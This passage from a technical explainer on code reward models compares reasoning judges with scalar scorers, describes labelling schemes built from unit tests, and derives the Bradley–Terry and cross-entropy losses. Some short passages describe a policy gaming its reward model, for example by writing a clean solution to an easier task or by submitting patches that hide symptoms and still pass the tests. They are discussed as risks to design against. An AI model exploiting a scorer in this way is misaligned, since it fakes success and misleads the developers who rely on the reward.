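Long reasoning matters more for larger judges. Removing it lowers the smallest judge's score by 9 points and the largest's by 26. Most of this effect comes from the length of the reasoning. When both kinds of judge were limited to 4,096 tokens, those that habitually reason at length led by only 2.4 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 1.3 at 7 billion and 8.4 at 14 billion. Raising the limit from 8,192 to 16,384 tokens added almost 12 points for the largest judge but less than 2 for the smallest, which seems unable to make much use of the extra tokens.

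On-policy training shows the opposite pattern. Without it, the smallest judge did worse than guessing, because only 43% of its answers contained a verdict that software could read. Many of the others never ended. At 14 billion parameters, removing on-policy training lowered the score by less than 7 points and cut the cost per step to about a fifth. A 781-step training run then costs roughly $5,500, including the cost of creating the fixed collection of answers, instead of $28,900.

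As a compromise, Venkatkrishna and colleagues produced answers in larger batches and updated the judge four times on each batch. At 14 billion parameters, this judge reached 75.3%, barely better than the judge trained on stored answers, and cost $31.14 per step.

Negative samples added 12 or 13 points at every model size. They also improved the judge's ranking of whole lists, which the study measures with Kendall's tau (1 is a perfect order and 0 is an uninformative one). At 14 billion parameters, tau was 0.52 with the full recipe and 0.41 without negative samples.

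The exact size of this effect is uncertain because it depends heavily on how one trains a judge on correct answers alone. The 67.2% in the table comes from a version that used at most five correct answers per question, while a version that used all of them reached only 51.2%. That 16-point difference is larger than the measured effect of the negative samples, so a better version of this judge might shrink the gap further.

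The starting model matters about as much as the recipe. When Venkatkrishna and colleagues applied the full recipe to Olmo3, another model with 7 billion parameters, it scored 76.1% instead of 65.1%. Long reasoning was again the most valuable part of the recipe. But they ran each experiment with only one random seed, so the small differences between recipes deserve little weight.

The full recipe also loses its advantage on Themis's benchmark, where most of the code doesn't resemble the contest programs used for training. At 14 billion parameters, the full recipe scored 85.3%, compared with 85.8% for the judge without on-policy training and 85.7% for the one without negative samples. Both differences are within the margin of error. The judge with short reasoning scored only 72.3%. For a large judge that will score varied code, the evidence that long reasoning is worth the extra compute is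 much stronger than the evidence that on-policy training is.

### Scalar scores against written scores

*Themis* and *Aletheia* seem to recommend opposite designs, although Paul and Gurevych worked on both. In *Themis*, Paul and colleagues conclude that scalar models are best for scoring code one program at a time without a reference solution. They say that generative models use their extra computation poorly and that their written scores are coarse. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna and colleagues argue that models which only output a number are brittle when a program is rewritten without changing its behaviour, and that reasoning judges are a promising remedy.

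The generative models in Themis at first appear to do worse than random guessing, which would score 50%. R3, a family of reasoning judges, averages 41.1% with 4 billion parameters, 43.2% with 8 billion and 45.4% with 14 billion. LMUnit, with 72 billion, averages 27.9%.

Ties are the most likely explanation. If a judge can output only a few different scores, it will often give both programs in a pair the same one. Preference accuracy counts the pairs in which the better program scores higher, so a tie does not count as correct.

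LMUnit very likely gave equal scores to most of the pairs that tested memory use, because it was right on only 6.9% of them. Without ties, it would have had to prefer the worse program 93% of the time, which would mean it could reliably tell the two programs apart. If it guessed on the pairs it didn't tie, about 86% of the pairs were ties.

The scalar models fit this explanation too. Some are barely better than chance, but none averages below 52%, as one would expect from models that almost never produce a tie. Paul and colleagues don't report tie rates alongside these results, so the explanation remains an inference.

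Unreadable answers can have the same effect. The small *Aletheia* judge without on-policy training scored 22.5% on Themis's benchmark. On *Aletheia*'s own tests, it gave a readable verdict 43% of the time. If it had given readable verdicts at the same rate on Themis's benchmark, and those verdicts had been random guesses, it would have scored about 21.6%.

This changes how to interpret a judge's accuracy when it is below 50%. Suppose the largest R3 model is right on 80% of the pairs to which it gives different scores. Its 45.4% accuracy would then mean that it gave both candidates the same score in 43% of pairs, and breaking those ties at random would raise its accuracy to 67%. The judge would be imprecise but still useful. Imprecision is a problem for best-of-n selection, where several candidates may share the top score, but it requires a different remedy than an inability to recognize good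 code.

Although some generative models fall below chance, NVIDIA's Qwen3-Nemotron-32B-GenRM-Principle averages 71.7%, slightly more than the 7-billion-parameter AceCodeRM. The largest CodeScaler averages 79.1% with a quarter as many parameters as NVIDIA's model.

*Aletheia* shows how to build a better reasoning judge, but it doesn't show that such a judge beats a scalar model trained on the same programs. Every model trained in the study was generative, and even the "short reasoning" judge writes an analysis before answering.

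*Aletheia*'s results on Themis's benchmark are the closest thing to a direct comparison. The table gives average preference accuracy, and the *Aletheia* judges were trained on the full recipe.

| Approximate size | Reasoning judge | CodeScaler | Themis-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 1.7 billion | 57.9% | 73.8% | 83.0% |
| 7 to 8 billion | 70.3% | 79.1% | 89.8% |
| 14 billion | 85.3% | | 91.2% |

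The scalar models outperform the reasoning judges at every size, but the judges improve faster as they grow. A small model has trouble reasoning correctly about code, and a long chain of steps gives it more chances to go wrong. At these sizes, a scalar model looks like the safer choice.

At 14 billion parameters the comparison is much closer, and two differences could explain the remaining gap. The judges were trained only to identify correct programs for contest problems, while Themis-RM was trained on all five qualities in the benchmark. The judges were also built on the older Qwen2.5 family, while Themis-RM was built on Qwen3. However, the judges could choose between programs instead of scoring each one alone, which should have helped them.

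### What a fair comparison would need

In a fair test, developers would train a scalar scorer and a reasoning judge from the same pretrained model, using the same labelled programs. They would then test each on one program at a time and on several programs together, with the scalar scorer returning a number for each program. Without all four combinations, they could not tell whether an advantage came from the written reasoning or from seeing the alternatives.

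The reasoning judge should also be able to give finer scores. It could write its analysis and then answer YES or NO, and software could compute the score from the probabilities of the two words, as SWE-RM does. This would keep the reasoning and remove nearly all the ties. The study should report the remaining ties and unreadable answers separately because they have different causes.

A judge and a scalar model of the same size can need different amounts of compute, because compute grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. Suppose a 14-billion-parameter judge reads 1,000 tokens and generates 8,000 to compare two programs. A 32-billion-parameter scalar model could score the same programs by reading about 700 tokens for each. The judge would need almost three times as much compute despite being less than half the size, and it would take much longer because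 it generates tokens one at a time. The comparison should therefore include a larger scalar model that uses as much compute as the judge.

The test should also include tasks for which every candidate is wrong. *Aletheia* tells the judge in its prompt that exactly one program is correct, but a policy working on a hard problem often won't produce any correct programs. A judge that can only name the best program would still have to pick one. This does little harm in best-of-n selection, since no choice would have been right, but in reinforcement learning it could reward a wrong program for being the least bad. A scorer that rates programs separately can give all of them a low score.

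## Where the training labels come from

Code reward models learn from tens or hundreds of thousands of labelled programs, far more than people could check by hand. Most developers therefore run unit tests on the programs once, store the results as labels, and train a network that can later score programs without tests. The network also learns any errors that faulty tests introduce into the labels.

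### From test results to preference pairs

Scalar models usually learn from *preference pairs*, each made up of two programs for the same task, with one labelled better. A language model first writes several programs for a task, and software runs each one on the task's tests. A rule then labels each program "good" or "bad" based on the number of tests it passes. The developer pairs good programs with bad ones, and training pushes the good program's score above the bad one's.

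Suppose a task has ten tests, and four candidate programs called W, X, Y and Z pass 10, 9, 6 and 0 of them. The training pairs that these candidates form depend on the rule used to turn test results into labels.

| Rule for a good program | Good | Bad | Pairs (better program first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: passes every test | W | X, Y, Z | W–X, W–Y, W–Z |
| Threshold: passes more than 70% | W, X | Y, Z | W–Y, W–Z, X–Y, X–Z |
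| Threshold of 80%, and the pair must differ by at least five tests | W, X | Y, Z | W–Z, X–Z |

The strict rule produces the pair W–X, which is probably the most instructive one because it compares a working program with one that almost works. Both threshold rules leave that pair out and use X as an example of good code, even though it failed a test.

The strict rule also has a drawback, since it gives X and Z the same label even though X passes nine tests and Z passes none. But the number of passed tests is a poor measure of how close a program is to being correct. Z might use the right method but fail all ten tests because it prints an extra word with every answer. X might use a method that is wrong in general but happens to work on nine small inputs.

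Under any of these rules, a task produces no pairs if all its programs pass or all of them fail. With eight programs and the strict rule, a task yields up to 16 pairs if four programs pass and 7 if one passes. Tasks of medium difficulty therefore supply most of the pairs, and few come from the problems that the language model solves least often.

### Strict labels or a threshold

Zhu and colleagues used the strict rule for CodeScaler and compared it with a 70% threshold. They trained one reward model on each kind of label, then used each reward model to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The table gives the average percentage of the policy's programs that were correct on each benchmark.

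| Benchmark | Strict labels | 70% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 24.80 | 24.20 |
| CodeContests | 33.94 | 35.04 |
| MBPP | 75.90 | 71.09 |
| CodeForces | 19.61 | 21.44 |
| Average | 38.56 | 37.94 |

The strict version has the higher average only because of MBPP, a set of elementary Python problems. On the other three benchmarks together, the threshold version leads 26.89 to 26.12. When the reward models pick the best of eight programs, the strict version leads on all four benchmarks, but its average lead is only half a point (42.88 against 42.41). Its largest lead, on CodeContests, amounts to about two problems out of 239.

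Zhu and colleagues think the threshold does worse because programs that pass most of their tests often contain real errors. That is plausible, but gaps this small could also be due to chance. The experiment is weak evidence for strict labels, and it applies to problems with reliable tests.

A threshold makes more sense when the tests themselves may be wrong. Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *ACECODER*, had a pipeline generate tests on a large scale from existing code data, because reliable rewards for code were scarce. They sampled programs for each question and built pairs from the pass rates. According to Zhu and colleagues, a program had to pass more than 80% of its tests to count as good, and the two programs in a pair had to differ by a minimum amount. (The gap of five tests in the table above is invented.)

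If each generated test had a 5% chance of having the wrong expected output, about 40% of ten-test suites would contain at least one wrong test, and a correct program would fail those suites under the strict rule. Under the 80% threshold, a program can fail one test in ten and still pass. The minimum gap removes pairs whose order could depend on one or two bad tests.

Such labels carry useful information. When Zeng and colleagues used their reward models to pick the best of 32 programs, results improved by an average of 10 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 5 points for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Zhu and colleagues ran their comparison on DeepCoder's more reliable tests, so it doesn't show which rule would have worked better on generated tests.

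### CodeScaler's good and bad programs

A developer also has to decide where the programs come from. One option is to prompt several existing language models. Zhu and colleagues instead trained Qwen3-8B-Base by RLVR on DeepCoder's verified problems and kept the programs it generated during training, eight per problem. The policy improved as it trained, so the programs ranged from poor to good. Their mistakes were also the kind that appear when a reward model is used to train a similar policy.

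The run lasted 250 steps, and Zhu and colleagues discarded everything from the first 100. They don't explain why, but they mention elsewhere that policies sometimes write incomplete fragments of code early in training. The scorer learns little about correctness from a pair in which the bad program is a fragment.

The remaining 150 steps yielded 52,574 pairs. If the run used the same batch size as the study's other runs (128 problems per step), the policy wrote about 154,000 programs in those steps, and each group of eight programs supplied fewer than three pairs on average. Zhu and colleagues made CodeScaler by further training Skywork-Reward-V2, a general-purpose reward model, on the code pairs, so the network didn't have to learn everything about judging answers from them.

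Both programs in each of these pairs attempt the given task, so a scorer could learn to recognize sound code without relying much on the task description. A policy could then exploit this by writing a clean solution to an easier problem. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues added pairs, equal to about 30% of the data, in which the bad program was written for a different task. For the summing task, the bad program might correctly sort a list.

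They tested the effect by training versions of the model with different shares of these pairs. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct program scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one.

| Share of wrong-task pairs | Average score of wrong-task programs | Lead of correct programs | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −6.87 | 15.42 | 0.911 |
| 30% | −14.85 | 23.40 | 0.990 |
| 50% | −17.45 | 25.68 | 0.990 |

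Adding the lead to the score in each row gives the average score for correct programs, which is 8.55 in the first two versions and 8.23 in the third. The extra pairs lowered the scores of wrong-task programs and barely changed those of correct programs. The test set also contained wrong-task programs, so the higher AUC partly reflects the skill these pairs directly trained. It doesn't establish that the scorer got better at finding bugs in programs that attempt the right task.

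### How weak tests mislead a scorer

Incorrect programs can pass a test suite that is too loose. With `sum_to(0) == 0` as the only test, as in the earlier example, candidates A and B are both labeled good. No training pair contains both, so the scorer can't learn from this task that B's off-by-one error matters. B is also labeled the better program in any pair with a candidate that fails.

A few of these errors can affect many training pairs. Suppose a policy writes eight programs, of which two are correct, two are incorrect but pass the tests, and four fail. The strict rule can pair each of the four passing programs with each of the four failing ones, which gives 16 pairs, and in eight of them the "good" program is incorrect. It also misses the four pairs that should rank the correct programs above the incorrect ones that pass.

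If every test in a loose suite is valid, the suite never labels an incorrect program better than a correct one, because the correct program passes everything. The scorer can still learn to prefer incorrect programs, because it applies what it learned from one task to others. The flowerbed problem has no tests for large inputs, so a slow recursive program counts as good. If many problems have this gap, the scorer may learn to treat plain recursion as a sign of quality. On a new problem, it could rank a slow recursive program above an efficient one, even if only the efficient one finishes in time.

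Tests that expect the wrong answer do more direct damage. Suppose a language model makes the same mistake as candidate B and writes the test `sum_to(3) == 3`. Candidate A fails, candidate B passes, and the resulting pair trains the scorer to rank B above A.

This is most likely when the same model writes the tests and the solutions that validate them, since it can make the same mistake in both. GPT-4o wrote both the solutions and the tests for KodCode's problems, and software checked them against each other. Paul and colleagues call methods like this circular and warn that they produce brittle or erroneous tests. KodCode also requires its tests to run every branch of the code, but a test can run a line without checking it properly. For example, `sum_to(0) == 0` runs all of candidate A but does not distinguish it from candidate B.

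Zhu and colleagues measured how such labels affect a reward model. They built a second version of CodeScaler from programs that a policy wrote while training on KodCode, then used both versions to train a policy on problems from rStarCoder. For comparison, the first row of this table shows results for the same policy trained with rStarCoder's own tests.

| Source of the reward | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | CodeForces |
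|---|---|---|---|
| rStarCoder's tests | 23.30 | 29.44 | 13.19 |
| CodeScaler with KodCode labels | 23.79 | 28.19 | 11.58 |
| CodeScaler with DeepCoder labels | 24.50 | 30.75 | 15.95 |

The reward model beat generated tests on all three benchmarks when trained with DeepCoder labels, but lost to them on two when trained with KodCode labels. The two datasets differ in their problems as well as their tests. DeepCoder consists mostly of contest problems, and the largest gap is on CodeForces, which is also a contest benchmark, so some of the advantage may come from similar problems rather than better labels.

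Developers can reduce these errors by generating more tests. In *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had one language model write 200 programs for each of a set of Python problems and another write 100 tests. They then chose the program that passed the most tests. With more tests, this method chose correct programs more often, especially on hard problems. With tests by GPT-4o, the gain was 11 points for programs by Llama3-8B and 5 points for programs by Llama3-70B. A wrong test has less effect on the choice when there are many other tests, but adding tests doesn't help if most of them share the same mistake.

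Ma and colleagues also filtered the tests they used to train their own test-writing model. They ran each test on a solution known to be correct, which exposes wrong expected answers, and had a language model repair the tests that failed. They then ran the tests on incorrect programs from a weaker model and discarded tests that didn't reject them. The same filter would suit tests used to label programs, but it needs a trusted solution, which synthetic problems lack. A weaker model may also make cruder mistakes than the policy, so a test could pass the filter and still miss the policy's subtler errors.

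### Labels for coding agents

SWE-RM learns from single attempts instead of pairs, and each attempt is labeled YES or NO according to the tests for the bug fix. Shum and colleagues collected more than 400,000 trajectories from Claude Sonnet 4 and two versions of Qwen3-Coder, Max and Flash. About 100,000 were usable, and these came from roughly 170 software projects. The earlier scorers that disclosed their training data had learned from about 3,000 trajectories and 10 or 11 projects.

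To remove bad labels, Shum and colleagues dropped every task that no attempt had solved, since the cause is typically an unfair test or a vague description. This also removes valid but very hard tasks, and it doesn't address tests that accept bad patches. Shum and colleagues believe that a large and varied dataset lets the model learn what correct work looks like despite the remaining errors. That is reasonable for random errors, which largely cancel out, but less convincing for systematic ones. If tests regularly accept patches that hide a symptom without fixing the cause, the model will learn to rate such patches as correct, and more data will only reinforce this.

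The amount of training data had a large effect. Shum and colleagues trained scorers on samples of different sizes and had each one pick from a growing number of attempts per task. As the number of attempts grew, scorers trained on more than 20,000 examples generally made better choices, while those trained on fewer than 5,000 sometimes made worse ones.

Extra candidates can hurt because a single badly overrated attempt can be chosen over a correct one. Suppose a poorly trained scorer has a 2% chance of giving any one attempt a very high score it doesn't deserve. The chance of at least one such attempt is 15% among 8 candidates and 48% among 32. A larger group is also more likely to contain a correct attempt, but that doesn't help if an incorrect one gets the top score.

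Training on more than 25,000 examples did little to improve the scorer's selection of the best attempt, but its scores became more trustworthy up to 100,000. Shum and colleagues measured this with *expected calibration error* (ECE), the average gap between the scores and the actual rate of success. ECE was 0.481 for a scorer trained on 500 examples, about seven times as high as with 100,000. A developer who only wants to pick the best attempt could therefore use far fewer examples than one who wants to read the score as a probability.

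#### The ratio of good to bad attempts

Shum and colleagues then kept the amount of data fixed and varied the ratio of successful to failed attempts. The table shows the ECE (lower is better) and the share of tasks solved when the scorer picked from 32 attempts by Flash or Max.

| Successes to failures | ECE, Flash | ECE, Max | Tasks solved, Flash | Tasks solved, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.080 | 0.121 | 62.0% | 71.0% |
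| 1:1 | 0.132 | 0.157 | 60.8% | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.235 | 0.371 | 61.0% | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.185 | 0.299 | 61.6% | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.349 | 0.541 | 60.2% | 70.6% |

They chose a 2:1 ratio of successful to failed attempts, which also had the highest AUC for both agents. However, Max solved four more of the 500 tasks with a 1:4 ratio. They had too few successful attempts to test ratios above 2:1.

The ratio affects calibration far more than selection, perhaps partly because calibration depends on how closely the share of successes in the training data matches the agent's success rate. Max solves 67.0% of these tasks without selection, and at a 2:1 ratio, 67% of the training examples are successes. At 1:8, only 11% are. A scorer that learned this 11% rate would underestimate Max's success rate by 56 points, close to the measured error of 0.541. The explanation fits Flash less well, because Flash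 solves 51.6% of tasks and yet 2:1 gave better calibration than 1:1. Even so, 2:1 may be a poor choice for scoring an agent that rarely succeeds, because the scores could be too high.

#### Mixing agents and sources

Scorers can train on attempts by the agent they will later judge, by a different agent, or by both. Shum and colleagues compared scorers trained on attempts by the judged agent (Flash or Max), on attempts by Claude Sonnet 4, and on a mixture of the two. For judging Flash, the mixture gave the best AUC, calibration and selection. For Max, it gave the highest AUC (0.751, against 0.727 and 0.728) but the worst selection, at 70.2% against 71.0% for the scorer trained on Max's own attempts. That difference in selection is four tasks, so the main evidence for mixing is AUC.

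The case for mixing collections of tasks is weaker. A scorer trained only on SWE-rebench, the best single collection, solved the same number of tasks as one trained on SWE-rebench, SWE-smith and SWE-Gym together. Its AUC was slightly higher and its calibration slightly worse. In practice, the other collections are useful because they supply more examples.

These choices can have effects that selection results don't show. Shum and colleagues trained two scorers on 20,000 examples each. The first used a 2:1 ratio and a mixture of agents and sources, and the second used a 1:4 ratio and only Claude's attempts on SWE-rebench. They improved selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points, but their AUCs differed by 0.095 and the first was about three times better calibrated.

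### Pairs from the history of real projects

Paul and colleagues trained Themis-RM on more than 350,000 pairs to cover code and qualities that tests miss. The pairs came from changes to real projects, programming contests, and programs with inserted bugs.

The changes are GitHub *commits*, which record a file before and after an edit, with a message from the programmer. The newer version is labeled the better program in the pair. Paul and colleagues searched openly licensed projects for commits that changed a single file, and they excluded uninformative messages such as "wip" and "yolo". They then used search terms for each quality, such as "edge case" for correctness and "memoize" for speed, and trained small classifiers on the matches to find more commits of each kind.

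The commit then had to belong to a merged pull request, meaning a proposal that the project had accepted, and it must never have been reverted. The project needed at least 15 stars, 5 contributors and 10 reported issues. Several language models had to agree that the edit had one clear purpose. Finally, because commits don't come with a task description, a language model wrote a realistic request that the code could satisfy.

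A merged commit shows that a programmer made a change for a stated reason and that the project accepted it. Paul and colleagues describe this as implicit human validation of the change's intent, which is weaker than evidence that the change worked. The reviewer may not have run the code. A faulty fix can go unreverted because nobody noticed the fault or because a later commit repaired it. The request was also written after the change, so the old version may satisfy it as well as the new one does.

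A commit can also improve one quality while worsening another. Storing earlier results makes a program faster but uses more memory, so the same edit could be right for one pair and wrong for another. Paul and colleagues handle this with the scoring instruction mentioned earlier. They name exactly one quality in 65% of the training examples, list all five in 20%, and give no criteria in the remaining 15%.

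Inserting a bug makes it clearer which of two programs is better. Paul and colleagues took answers from existing datasets and had errors added to them, much as deleting `+ 1` turns candidate A into candidate B. The altered program is almost certainly worse, so labelling the pair doesn't require running it. But the original may already have been incorrect, and artificial bugs may be easier to spot than the mistakes a policy makes on its own. The contest data supplies pairs for correctness, speed and memory use.

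Training on several qualities didn't make Themis-RM worse at judging correctness. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 91.75% on correctness pairs, compared with 90.31% for a version trained only on correctness pairs. The full version had more training data, so the comparison doesn't show that pairs about speed or security are especially useful for judging correctness.

Paul and colleagues also trained the network on more than 110,000 general preference pairs, covering both text and code, before training it on the main code data. When they left out the extra terms they normally add to the training objective, skipping this stage lowered accuracy on correctness from 89.43% to 86.43%. Accuracy on speed and memory use barely changed, which suggests that a scorer learns little from general preferences about how efficiently a program runs.

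## The training objective

The network is trained to lower a *loss*, a single number calculated by a formula from the network's current scores. For preference pairs, the usual loss comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bradley–Terry reward models are the most common kind of reward model.

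### From two scores to a loss

The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a positive strength. An item's chance of winning a comparison is its own strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Since a reward model's score r can be negative, the strength is e to the power of r. If the better program scores r₊ and the worse one scores r₋, the probability that the better one wins is:

```
P = e^r₊ / (e^r₊ + e^r₋)
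  = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₊ − r₋))
  = sigmoid(r₊ − r₋)
```

The second line comes from dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r₊. The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Chess ratings use the same formula on a different scale.

Training looks for the parameters that make the labels in the data as probable as possible. If the pairs are independent, the probability of all the labels is the product of the probabilities for each pair. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. Zhu and colleagues train CodeScaler on the resulting loss, averaged over all pairs:

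```
loss = −ln sigmoid(r₊ − r₋)
```

Suppose the scorer gives the preferred candidate, A, a score of 2.0 and candidate B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the predicted probability that A is better is 0.818 and the loss is 0.201. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.182 and the loss would be 1.701.

### Which pairs teach the most

The *gradient* measures how much the loss changes when a score changes slightly. With m for the gap r₊ − r₋, the gradients are:

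```
d loss / d r₊ = −(1 − sigmoid(m))
d loss / d r₋ =   1 − sigmoid(m)
```

Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss, so each pair pushes the better program's score up and the worse program's score down. The gradient of the loss with respect to each score has the same magnitude, which equals the probability that the scorer currently gives to the worse program being better.

| Gap (better minus worse) | Probability that the better program wins | Loss | Force on each score |
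|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.047 | 3.049 | 0.953 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.201 | 0.182 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The loss gradient with respect to the score gap is about 0.5% as large for a pair with a gap of 6 as for a pair with a gap of 0, so the scorer learns almost nothing more from the first pair. In the test of wrong-task programs described earlier, CodeScaler scored the correct programs 23.4 points higher on average. In training, a pair with that gap would produce a gradient of less than one ten-billionth. Teng and colleagues, who use the same loss for their Verilog scorer, accept a pair only if the worse program's pass rate is above zero, which removes many of the easiest contrasts.

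The loss is calculated the same way whether the scorer or the label is wrong. If a faulty test reverses the label on a pair that the scorer ranks correctly by 3 points, the gradient with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of 0.953 and pushes the scores in the wrong direction. This magnitude never exceeds 1, so one bad label can't overwhelm the rest of the data, but many labels with the same fault can.

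Label errors also affect how far apart the scores end up. Suppose that in a large group of similar pairs, the labels favour one kind of program 90% of the time. The loss is lowest when the scorer predicts 90%, which requires a score gap of about 2.2. If the labels always agree, there is no best gap, because widening it always lowers the loss. The spread of the scores depends partly on how consistent the labels are and when training stops, so a 3-point gap can mean different things in two reward models.

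For a scorer with a scalar head, the gradient for the head's weights w is −(1 − sigmoid(m)) × (h₊ − h₋), where h₊ and h₋ are the final vectors of the two programs. Candidates A and B differ by four characters, so their vectors may start out almost identical. If so, the head learns little from the pair, however wrong its ranking is, until the layers below it learn to produce different vectors for them.

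### Why a raw score has no fixed zero

Adding the same constant c to both scores leaves the loss unchanged:

```
(r₊ + c) − (r₋ + c) = r₊ − r₋
```

Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 give the same probability and loss as 2.0 and 0.5. Hugging Face's documentation for TRL, the training library that Themis builds on, calls the Bradley–Terry model "underdetermined" for this reason.

The constant can even differ from task to task, because both programs in a pair are answers to the same task. Suppose a scorer gives these scores:

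| Task | Correct program | Incorrect program | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum the numbers from 1 to n | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.201 |
| Sort a list | −3.0 | −4.5 | 0.201 |

The loss is the same for both tasks, yet the incorrect summing program scores higher than the correct sorting program. Since one network scores every task, its scores may be roughly comparable across tasks in practice, but the loss doesn't require it. CodeScaler's wrong-task pairs don't ensure this comparability either, because the scorer evaluates both programs in a pair against the same task description.

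This matters to a developer who wants to apply one cutoff to every task, such as accepting any program that scores above 3, but not to best-of-n selection, where all the candidates answer the same task. Zhu and colleagues also point out that a raw Bradley–Terry score has no guaranteed minimum for invalid input, so they transform the scores before using them to train a policy.

A raw score also isn't a probability of correctness, even after a sigmoid maps it to between 0 and 1. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that one program is better than another, and both could be wrong. In the black and white balls example, CodeScaler gave the incorrect program 7.53 and the correct one 3.97. Under this formula, the gap of 3.56 implies a 97% probability that the incorrect program is better.

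Differences in scale may also make separately trained scorers hard to combine. Paul and colleagues trained one model for each of their five qualities and merged the models' parameters into a single network. The merged model averaged 77.07% on their benchmark, while a model trained on all five together averaged 89.78%. They think the merged model probably did worse because Bradley–Terry training let the separate models develop very different score scales.

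### Cross-entropy on pass/fail labels

The main alternative needs no pairs. The scorer predicts a probability p that one program passes its tests, and training uses the *cross-entropy* loss:

```
loss = −ln p          if the program passed
loss = −ln(1 − p)     if the program failed
```

The binary cross-entropy loss for a prediction of 0.9 is 0.105 if the program passes and 2.303 if it fails. If the network can't distinguish between 100 programs and 70 of them pass, predicting 0.7 for each gives the lowest average loss, so the loss directly trains the network to output the probability that a program passes.

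Binary cross-entropy fixes the zero point of the scores, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between them. Suppose the predicted probability that a program is correct is the sigmoid of its score. If a correct program scores 2.0 and an incorrect one scores 0.5, their cross-entropy losses add up to 1.101. Subtracting 1.25 from both scores lowers that total to 0.774 but leaves the Bradley–Terry loss at 0.201.

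Cross-entropy can also use tasks whose programs all passed or all failed, which produce no preference pairs. However, it rewards the scorer for recognizing easy tasks. Suppose 90% of programs pass on half the tasks and 10% pass on the other half. A scorer that outputs 0.9 for every program on an easy task and 0.1 for every program on a hard one has an average loss of 0.325, less than half the 0.693 it would get by always outputting 0.5. Its probabilities are accurate on average, but it can't rank two programs for the same task. Its Bradley–Terry loss is no lower than that of a scorer that gives every program the same score, because its scores are tied in every pair.

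Cross-entropy also does not guarantee accurate probabilities on new programs. A large network can fit its training labels almost perfectly and learn to give probabilities close to 0 or 1, which makes it overconfident on unfamiliar code. Its probabilities will be inaccurate too if the policy's programs are correct more or less often than those in the training data, as in the experiment with different ratios of good to bad attempts.

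CodeScaler, Themis-RM and the Verilog scorer use the Bradley–Terry loss, and Paul and colleagues also count AceCodeRM among the scalar models trained on preference pairs. SWE-RM uses a form of cross-entropy, because it learns by next-token prediction to answer YES or NO. For a successful attempt, the loss has two parts:

```
−ln P(YES) = −ln(score) − ln(P(YES) + P(NO))
```

In the earlier example, YES had a probability of 0.819 and NO had 0.165, which gave a score of 0.832. The loss of 0.200 is the sum of 0.184 for the score and 0.016 for the probability given to other words. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on a pass/fail label, and the second trains the model to answer YES or NO.

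There is little evidence about which approach is better under otherwise equal conditions. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues describe a similar gap for general-purpose reward models, where the alternative to Bradley–Terry is usually to predict a numerical rating. Public datasets didn't allow a fair comparison because the two methods need differently formatted data, so Wang and colleagues added preference labels to a dataset that already had ratings. A fair comparison should be easier for code, because the same test results can supply both preference pairs and pass/fail labels.

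### The two terms that Themis adds

Paul and colleagues collected their training pairs in advance instead of taking them from the policy that the scorer would later judge. They thought this increased the risk that a policy would exploit the scorer's mistakes, so they added two terms to the Bradley–Terry loss. The intended loss is almost certainly:

```
loss = −ln sigmoid(r₊ − r₋)
       − λ ln P(better program | task)
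       + μ (r₊ + r₋)²
```

Here λ and μ are small positive numbers that set the weight of each term.

The λ term is a language-modelling loss that trains the network to keep predicting the tokens of the better program while it learns to score. Without this term, training could discard any information that doesn't help to separate the training pairs, even if it would help with unfamiliar code. The term applies only to the better program, so the network isn't trained to generate the worse one.

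The μ term penalizes scores whose sum is far from zero. With scores of 2.0 and 0.5, the squared sum is 6.25. Subtracting 1.25 from both scores reduces it to zero without changing the Bradley–Terry loss, so the term determines the additive constant that pairwise training doesn't. It doesn't directly limit the gap between the scores, since 50 and −50 also add up to zero.

The formula in the paper has a minus sign in front of all three terms, so it appears to reward large sums instead of penalizing them. This is very probably a misprint. With that sign, training could lower the loss indefinitely by adding a larger and larger constant to every score, because the other two terms wouldn't change. The paper's appendix calls μ a "reward centering" coefficient, and Paul and colleagues describe the term as a "magnitude penalty" in the project's README. These descriptions don't confirm which sign the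 training code used, but training with the printed sign seems very unlikely to produce a stable model.

Paul and colleagues also tried raising μ to 0.1 and 0.5. The scores then varied too little, and accuracy fell, especially when the scorer had to rank a whole list of programs. A possible reason is that the penalty in the formula pushes the two scores in each pair to add up to zero. In the earlier example with programs W, X, Y and Z, the strict rule pairs W with each of the others. If every pair's scores added up to zero, X, Y and Z would all have the same score and could not be ranked, even though X passes nine tests and Z passes none.

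### What each part contributed

Themis-RM's first training stage, on general preferences, uses the same loss. Paul and colleagues wanted the network to learn broad standards such as relevance, helpfulness and harmlessness before it learned to compare code. Some of the examples come from retrieval datasets, which match a query with the text or code that answers it. Training goes through the general pairs twice, then the code pairs once.

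Paul and colleagues trained two reduced versions of the 8-billion-parameter model to measure what these choices contributed. The table shows preference accuracy on their benchmark, and the average covers all five qualities.

| Version | Average | Correctness | Speed | Memory use | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 89.78% | 91.75% | 83.65% | 92.04% | 86.06% |
| Without the two added terms | 87.23% | 89.43% | 81.98% | 88.96% | 82.55% |
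| Without the added terms or general preference training | 85.14% | 86.43% | 81.94% | 88.79% | 80.58% |

Removing both added terms together lowered the average by about 2.6 points, with the largest drop in readability. The gain could come mostly from either term. Language modelling seems the more likely source, because the penalty shifts scores, and shifting two scores by the same amount can't change their order. But the penalty also affects how the network trains, and only training with one term at a time could separate their effects.

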